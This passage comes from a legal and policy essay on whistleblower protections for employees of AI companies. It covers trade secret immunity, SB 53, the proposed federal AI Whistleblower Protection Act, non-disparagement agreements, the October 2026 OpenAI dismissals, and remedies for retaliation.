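Michael Pircio did much better. He worked for Clearsulting, a consultancy that helped the power company FirstEnergy comply with Sarbanes-Oxley. After a bribery scandal implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, he downloaded 57 of FirstEnergy's files, allegedly after Clearsulting had fired him. He gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. In *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio dismissed the trade secret claims before the companies could demand any evidence from him.

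The companies argued that Pircio might have had other motives, so he hadn't acted "solely" to report a violation. Judge Calabrese called this speculation and wrote that even impure motives would not have changed the result, because nobody alleged that Pircio had shared the files with anyone except his lawyer and, through the lawyer, the government. The companies also argued that the immunity covers disclosing secrets but not acquiring them. Calabrese replied that exceeding one's permissions is not on the statute's list of "improper means", and that it would be nonsensical to protect a whistleblower for handing over documents but not for obtaining them.

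Pircio won early dismissal partly because the companies had attached to their complaint a letter in which his lawyer stated exactly who had received the files. Loftus had no such letter. As *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) explains, a judge at that stage must rely on the allegations in the complaint, and Unum, which sued first, had written them. In 1-800 Remodel v. Bodor, a 2018 California case, the judge couldn't tell from the complaint whether the employee had reported to a state agency in confidence, and let the suit continue.

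Taylor and Stein advise companies to get to court first and test every element of the immunity aggressively. A company that has read the *FirstEnergy* decision will presumably leave the lawyer's letter out of its complaint. The employee may then win, but only after months of litigation against an opponent with far more money.

The immunity also leaves other claims open. Calabrese accepted that it doesn't cover the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access to computers. The claim under that law failed anyway, because Pircio had misused access he already had rather than hacking in. The Supreme Court adopted a similarly narrow reading of the law three months later, in Van Buren v. United States. Calabrese left part of the contract claim and a claim under Ohio's computer-crime law for the state courts.

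An employee at an AI company would therefore be much safer taking a few relevant files she is allowed to open and giving them to one lawyer than copying everything she can find. But these are trial-court rulings, and other courts need not follow them.

### An older privilege and a wider immunity

Before 2016, whistleblowers relied mainly on a common-law privilege. Section 40 of the Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute that courts often consult, describes it. According to the passage Sprankling quotes, a privilege is likely to apply to the disclosure of information "relevant to public health or safety", or to a crime, a tort or another matter of substantial public concern. That wording doesn't require that anyone broke the law, so the privilege suits an employee reporting a lawful danger better than the federal immunity does.

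The common-law privilege is also much less predictable. A judge decides whether it applies only after the employee has spoken, by weighing the nature of the information, the reason for disclosing it and how the employee got it. A court might also doubt whether such a privilege can defeat a claim under the federal statute. Few lawyers could therefore tell a client confidently that the privilege would protect her.

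Sprankling proposes writing the danger exception into any future federal AI statute. It would give immunity to anyone who confidentially discloses an AI-related trade secret to a designated official, if they have reason to believe the secret poses a significant risk to public health or safety. This would do companies little harm, because the secret would not become public. But his test differs from the "substantial and specific" danger standard, so an employee could be immune from a trade secret suit and still lose her job, or be protected from firing and still be liable for the disclosure.

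*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) avoids the mismatch by proposing a simpler rule, that any disclosure the whistleblower statute protects should also carry immunity from civil and criminal liability. This seems the better design, provided that legislators choose the permitted recipients carefully. If the statute protected disclosure to anyone, an employee could publish a model's weights without liability.

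### When the evidence is itself dangerous

LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies obtain weights and algorithms by hiring a rival's staff, which would give developers less reason to invest in research. This is true of such a law, but serious proposals limit who can receive disclosures and never include competitors. The existing immunity also covers only disclosure. As Calabrese noted, a former employee who reports a secret to the government can still face a claim for later using it to compete.

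LawAI is also concerned that public disclosure of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign powers reproduce it, and this concern is harder to answer. In LawAI's example of a model that can be jailbroken into helping with bioweapons, the most convincing evidence would be the prompts that defeat the safeguards and the instructions the model wrote. A government expert might need both to verify the report, but the public could understand that the company had released a dangerous model without seeing either.

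Two AI companies recently had to make this separation themselves. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. In their statement, they support a faster move to newer, "post-quantum" encryption standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, but withhold the methods. Anyone who runs a vulnerable system can act on that warning, and an attacker learns much less from it than from the methods.

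The companies are also withholding the exact timeline of the discoveries. They write that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders cannot check this. If a company had waited for months, an employee could show this with a few dates and no mathematics. But she might struggle to name a law that set a deadline, and unless she suspected a violation of the law, the trade secret immunity would not cover her report, even if she made it confidentially to the government.

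The leading American precedent on security-sensitive disclosures is the case of Robert MacLean, an air marshal. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration briefed its marshals on a possible hijacking plot, then cancelled their overnight missions from Las Vegas, apparently to save money on hotels. MacLean complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office, without success, and then told a reporter. The agency reversed its decision within a day of the story appearing. It fired MacLean in 2006 for revealing sensitive security information.

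The Supreme Court ruled for him in Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean (2015). The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect disclosures "specifically prohibited by law". Only the agency's regulations had prohibited his disclosure, and the Court held that a regulation was not "law" in that sense. The government argued that such a ruling would endanger the public, but Chief Justice Roberts answered that this was a problem for Congress or the President to solve.

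Under the Act, federal employees may tell anyone about a substantial and specific danger, unless a statute bars the disclosure or the President has ordered the information kept secret. Even then, they may report it to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower cases. A legislature could write a similar rule for AI companies. It would list what employees may not publish, such as model weights, working attack methods and instructions for making pathogens, and protect reports of those things only if they are made through secure channels. The list would have to be short and exact, because if it included anything a company marked "sensitive", companies would decide what their employees could reveal.

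### Secure offices and permitted recipients

LawAI recommends that a federal law create a hotline or a government office to receive AI reports. It adds that if companies fear for their secrets, the law could protect only reports made to that hotline or office. It suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security for this role, which the Biden administration had put in charge of gathering information from frontier developers. Ganz and Koch want any agency that receives reports to have technical AI expertise, or ready access to it. They also want deadlines, and cite the European Directive, which requires the recipient to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months.

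An office that receives warnings needs expertise as much as security. A lawyer in a state attorney general's office can keep a file confidential but may be unable to tell whether a claimed attack on an encryption system works. An office that cannot judge a report is likely to take no action or to ask the company about it.

Making one office the only protected recipient would be a mistake, however well it was staffed. The government buys AI models and may share responsibility for the decision an employee wants to report. MacLean's complaint was about the agency that controlled the information. The law should also protect employees who report to members of Congress or a second agency, at least when they say only that the danger exists and give the hazardous details to the secure office alone.

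SB 53 and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act each allow employees to report to several recipients, but their lists differ. The last column of the table lists who may receive a trade secret under the federal immunity when the employee suspects a violation.

| Recipient | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Trade secret immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Rarely needed, since the secret stays inside the company |
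| Colleague able to investigate or fix the problem | Yes, if also a covered employee | Yes | Rarely needed |
| Federal regulator or law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's attorney general | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Member of Congress | Unclear, since the Act mentions only "a federal authority" | Yes | Probably, as a federal official |
| The employee's own lawyer | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
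| Outside researchers, the press or the public | No | No | No |

The main recipients missing from the federal bill are state regulators and attorneys general. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add them, to match their proposal that the bill also cover breaches of state AI laws. In California, the Office of Emergency Services collects reports of critical safety incidents, but SB 53 does not list it as a recipient for an employee's danger report. An employee could easily report there by mistake, and would then have to rely on section 1102.5, which requires a violation of law.

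### Going public

In July 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, published two papers with different recommendations on public disclosure. Ganz and Koch don't recommend protecting it in the United States. Gitau and colleagues, who include Ganz and Koch, urge Congress to protect it if a report has brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, if the danger is imminent and serious, or if the employee reasonably believes that reporting would be futile or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence. They would exclude classified information.

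The only reason Ganz and Koch give is that such protection is "unprecedented in the US", and Gitau and colleagues agree that it lacks precedent. This is wrong for federal employees. MacLean went to a reporter and Teresa Chambers spoke to *The Washington Post*, and both won under the Whistleblower Protection Act. Extending that protection to private-sector employees would be a large step and might lose the bill votes, but Congress could draw on decades of its own experience.

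Gitau and colleagues argue that the bill's silence forces employees to choose between using official channels that may not be working and losing all protection by going public. They also present public disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation, since companies could innovate freely if insiders were able to warn the public. MacLean's case supports them, because he tried two official channels first and publicity then corrected the problem in a day.

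The best argument against protecting public disclosures is that they can't be undone. An employee who misjudges a danger in a report to an agency wastes some officials' time, but one who publishes a working attack to prove her point may cause the harm she feared. A trade secret that becomes generally known also permanently loses its legal protection. Excluding classified information doesn't solve the problem, because much of the hazardous information inside AI companies is not classified.

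Their exception for employees who expect retaliation is also too wide. Most people who consider blowing the whistle expect some retaliation, often with good reason, so many could skip the official channels. Congress could drop that exception, keep the ones for inaction and imminent danger, and exclude hazardous details from protection whether or not the government has classified them. If an agency ignored an employee's report, she could then tell a newspaper that her company had released a model after it failed a bioweapons test, but she could not publish what the model had written.

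## What stops employees from speaking even when the law protects them?

An employee with a clear legal right to report a danger may still keep quiet. She may have signed a contract that seems to forbid the report, or she may expect to lose her shares, visa or career long before a court rules in her favour.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign an agreement that permanently barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. The threat appears to date from 2017, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

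Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He said the equity he gave up by refusing was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. He remained free to criticise OpenAI, but he could not reveal its secrets because the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

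OpenAI backed down within days of a Vox report on 17 May. It told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, released them from their non-disparagement agreements unless the promise was mutual, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit terms. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to equity. Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. Anthropic dropped similar terms from its severance agreements that summer. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law, but the SEC has not said publicly whether it acted.

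AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, yet the terms became public only after Kokotajlo refused them. Some signatories probably had no criticism to make, but the signatories' long silence about the agreement itself suggests that it kept people from speaking.

### Why an unenforceable contract still deters

A court would probably not enforce a contract that stopped someone from reporting a crime to the government, but an employee who doesn't know this may still stay silent. For *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed specialists from six organisations that assist whistleblowers or advise employers. Most said that broad or unclear NDAs discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees may not realise this. An employee can ask a lawyer, but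 the fee is also a deterrent, and she may fear an expensive lawsuit even if she expects to win. The specialists' opinions are based on experience, but they don't show how many reports NDAs prevent.

An NDA can deter employees from making disclosures that the law would protect. If a company sued an engineer for breaking her NDA by making a protected disclosure, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would defeat the suit. But the bill would not help an engineer who reads her NDA and says nothing, because she has made no disclosure to protect.

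SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits any action that impedes someone from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation. A company can break the rule just by imposing a contract that restricts such reports, even if the contract deters nobody. GAO found that by November 2024 the SEC had brought 32 enforcement actions over efforts to impede reports and only five over retaliation. The largest penalty for impeding a report was $18 million. The rule applies to private companies too, but it covers only reports to the SEC. A contract that kept an employee from telling California's attorney general about a failed bioweapons test would not break the rule unless it also discouraged reporting securities violations to the SEC.

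Gitau and colleagues want Congress to add a similar rule to the federal bill. Their draft would forbid any agreement that an employee could reasonably read as restricting a protected disclosure, which would make companies responsible for vague wording.

California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce a contract that "prevents" a covered employee from making a disclosure the Act protects, as the text in AGORA shows. It also forbids new contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures protected by section 1102.5. The word "prevents" is weaker than "impedes". A company could argue that a vague NDA doesn't prevent disclosure, because no court would apply it to a protected report. SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring developers to notify covered employees of their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing every year. Developers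 need not notify engineers outside the safety team, who may be the most likely to misread their NDAs.

These rules let a company pay a departing employee not to criticise it in public, provided the agreement doesn't restrict protected reports. Companies could at least state clearly that their agreements allow such reports. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave only Anthropic full marks for stating that its agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety, according to AIWI. OpenAI and Google scored seven out of ten, and Meta and xAI scored zero.

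### Blacklisting in a small field

A specialist told GAO that some whistleblowers expect trouble at their current employer but fear blacklisting more, because it can shut them out of their whole profession. This fear is reasonable in frontier AI, where only a few companies have the models and computing power that researchers need. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would ban blacklisting, but the ban would be very hard to enforce. A company rarely explains why it didn't interview someone, and it may have acted on a rumour without any request from the person's former employer.

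Nobody appears to have published systematic data on what happens to AI whistleblowers' careers. The careers of the seven people who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter by name are limited but fairly encouraging evidence. Neel Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind. Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, work at Anthropic. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project and Jacob Hilton runs the Alignment Research Center, both non-profits.

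But these were well-regarded researchers who signed a general letter with famous supporters, and none of them revealed a company secret. An unknown engineer who reports her manager to a regulator may fare much worse. The letter's anonymous signatories, four of whom then worked at OpenAI, evidently thought the risk was real.

### The October 2026 dismissals

An employer can also damage an employee's reputation through the reason it gives for firing them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had "parted ways" with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni the week before, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers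 in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on a commitment between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations (Koch 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

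OpenAI had good reason to worry about leaks. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected that model designs had reached an outside expert, and its dismissal of the three researchers followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Most employers would dismiss a researcher who passed on designs without permission, and believing the recipient was trustworthy would be a poor excuse.

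The public evidence is thin, however. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but security-conscious people also use them routinely. OpenAI has not said publicly what information it thinks the three shared.

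Twenty House Democrats asked the company that question in a letter of 29 October and set a deadline of 13 November for its answer. By early December, none of the three researchers appeared to have sued, and no agency appeared to have acted over the dismissals. California's investigation of OpenAI and its lawsuit concern the security incidents.

Colleagues can't tell whether the three leaked designs or just annoyed executives, so a cautious employee will assume that she could lose her job for either.

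### Whether METR is a protected recipient

Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). He withheld judgement on OpenAI's dismissals until more facts were known.

The California statutes support him on the law, since they do not list METR, a private non-profit, as a recipient of protected disclosures. OpenAI's invitation to METR may have given Korbak permission to talk to it, but that permission would not by itself protect him legally, because an employer may generally fire an at-will employee for how she carries out an authorised task.

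The researchers would have a better case if they had also raised a suitable concern inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If an employee told her manager that the company was denying an evaluator access that the framework promised, she would be reporting a violation of law to someone the law lets her report to. Firing her for that report would be illegal, even though the law did not protect her conversations with the evaluator. No court has tested this argument, and it isn't publicly known whether any of the three researchers made such a report.

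Bullock is right that the law should not protect disclosures to every outside group, because any employee could then choose a sympathetic organisation and give it the company's secrets. But a legislature could safely protect employees who answer questions, within an agreed scope, from an evaluator the company has let in, because the company has chosen to trust that evaluator and can bind it to secrecy by contract. On 16 November OpenAI began a programme of assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for discussions with employees. Such a protocol could define the scope.

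### Proving why the company acted

When a company claims it fired a whistleblower for misconduct, SB 53 applies a two-step test. The employee must first show that her protected disclosure was probably a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If a jury thought this 60% likely, the company would win under the usual civil standard of proof but would probably lose under SB 53. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act also requires the employee to show only a contributing factor before the burden shifts to the employer.

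The test doesn't help someone who disclosed only to an unprotected recipient. It is also hard to apply when the company has mixed motives. For example, an engineer might report a danger to the attorney general in March, and in April the company might search her devices, find that she once emailed a confidential design to a friend, and fire her. If the company searched everyone's devices and has always fired people for such emails, it should win. If it searched only hers, her report may have led to the dismissal even though the breach was real, and the jury has to guess whether she would have been fired without the report. An employer with very broad confidentiality rules can probably find a breach by almost anyone.

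Safety testers face a further problem because raising risks is their job. Ganz and Koch warn that employers can argue that such employees were not blowing the whistle. California's Section 1102.5 rules out this argument, but other states don't consistently do so. A bill Senator Grassley introduced in March 2026 would protect disclosures made in the normal course of duty, but only for federal employees (congress.wiki, 2026). Even where the law covers a tester's reports, she may struggle to prove that one of them led to her dismissal, because the company can point to the others it accepted without complaint.

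Gitau and colleagues propose that Congress copy California's SB 497, which presumes retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected disclosure. This would help the tester who files 20 reports a year, because a dismissal would almost always fall within 90 days of one. The employer can rebut the presumption by giving a convincing reason, which a well-run company should have on file. This answers the objection employers may raise that the rule would cast suspicion on every dismissal from a safety team. The presumption would help other employees less, because close timing is already good evidence that a report contributed to a dismissal, and the presumption would not settle whether the company would have fired them anyway.

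### Equity, visas and court orders

An employee who can prove retaliation may still recover much less than she lost. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% was equity. That leaves $240,000 to $312,000 in cash. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would award double back pay, but if a court counted only cash pay, a year's award would be $480,000 to $624,000. That is roughly the engineer's total pay for a year, so the doubling would do little more than make up for the excluded equity.

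Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably lets employees recover equity, but they note that courts have treated lost equity as speculative, and that one court recently held that stock options are not wages. They want the bill to name equity explicitly. This fix is simple and sensible, and it matters most to senior staff, who often have the most unvested equity and know the most about the company's decisions. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, a court can value them much more easily. But the change would not have helped Kokotajlo, who had made no protected disclosure. He risked his equity by refusing to sign a contract, so he needed a rule against such contracts.

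Many researchers hold visas, such as the H-1B, that depend on their employer's sponsorship, so losing a job can mean having to leave the country, and money can't fully compensate for that. The bill does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues would treat withdrawing sponsorship in response to a disclosure as retaliation. An employee who made a credible showing could get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her case continued. An employee who expected to be laid off might file a weak complaint to gain time, so the government would have to check the documents carefully. That risk seems acceptable, because a deported worker can hardly pursue her claim.

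A court order that keeps the employee in her job during the case could protect her salary, vesting and visa together. SB 53 already allows such orders for covered employees. The court needs only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred, and it must consider the effect on other employees' willingness to speak. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the company may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to provide similar orders. One could have helped Teresa Chambers, the police chief who waited more than six years for the board to cancel her dismissal.

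The main difficulty is security, because a company that honestly suspects an employee of leaking model designs shouldn't have to give her access to them during the case. A judge could order the company to keep paying and sponsoring her but let it suspend her access to sensitive systems. She would lose the chance to observe any further danger, but she could afford to continue her case.

### Contractors and outside testers

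These remedies do not help people whom the statute does not cover. Amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The federal bill would cover contractors, but probably not the staff of an independent evaluator. They work for the evaluator, which may test a developer's models under an unpaid partnership, so they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. Yet they may be the first to notice that the developer has published only its favourable results.

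Congress has dealt with a similar gap before. Gitau and colleagues report that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley were dismissed, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later held that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. Staff at a firm that Anthropic pays to test its models may therefore already be protected if they report shareholder fraud. It is less clear that an unpaid partner counts as a contractor.

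Gitau and colleagues would protect any person or organisation that a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. This is the right group to cover, but developers might respond by letting fewer evaluators in. A developer can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back, so every decision not to do so could lead to a lawsuit. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring large developers to have outside evaluations, or by protecting individual testers from dismissal and blacklisting while leaving developers free to choose which organisations they work with.

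### The size of the penalty

The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 left California's existing penalty for retaliation unchanged at $10,000 per violation. Large frontier developers have revenue above $500 million, so each penalty is less than 0.002% of their revenue, a share that would come to less than one dollar of a $50,000 salary. SB 53's maximum penalty for breaking a safety framework is 100 times higher. The institute notes that a lawsuit by the employee could still deter the company, since she can win damages and a court order.

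Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation. A company with revenue of $5 billion could pay $50 million, nearly three times the SEC's largest penalty for impeding a report. They also propose prison sentences of up to one year for managers who knowingly retaliate, or up to five years if the employee had reported a serious danger.

Of these proposals, only a fine linked to revenue would be large enough to matter financially to a very large company. It could also make the company afraid to dismiss someone who had leaked model designs if that person had recently filed a report. The draft reduces this risk somewhat by capping the fine at 1% and requiring the Secretary of Labor to offer a hearing before imposing it. For the largest fines, Congress could also require proof that senior managers knew about the report and punished the employee for it.
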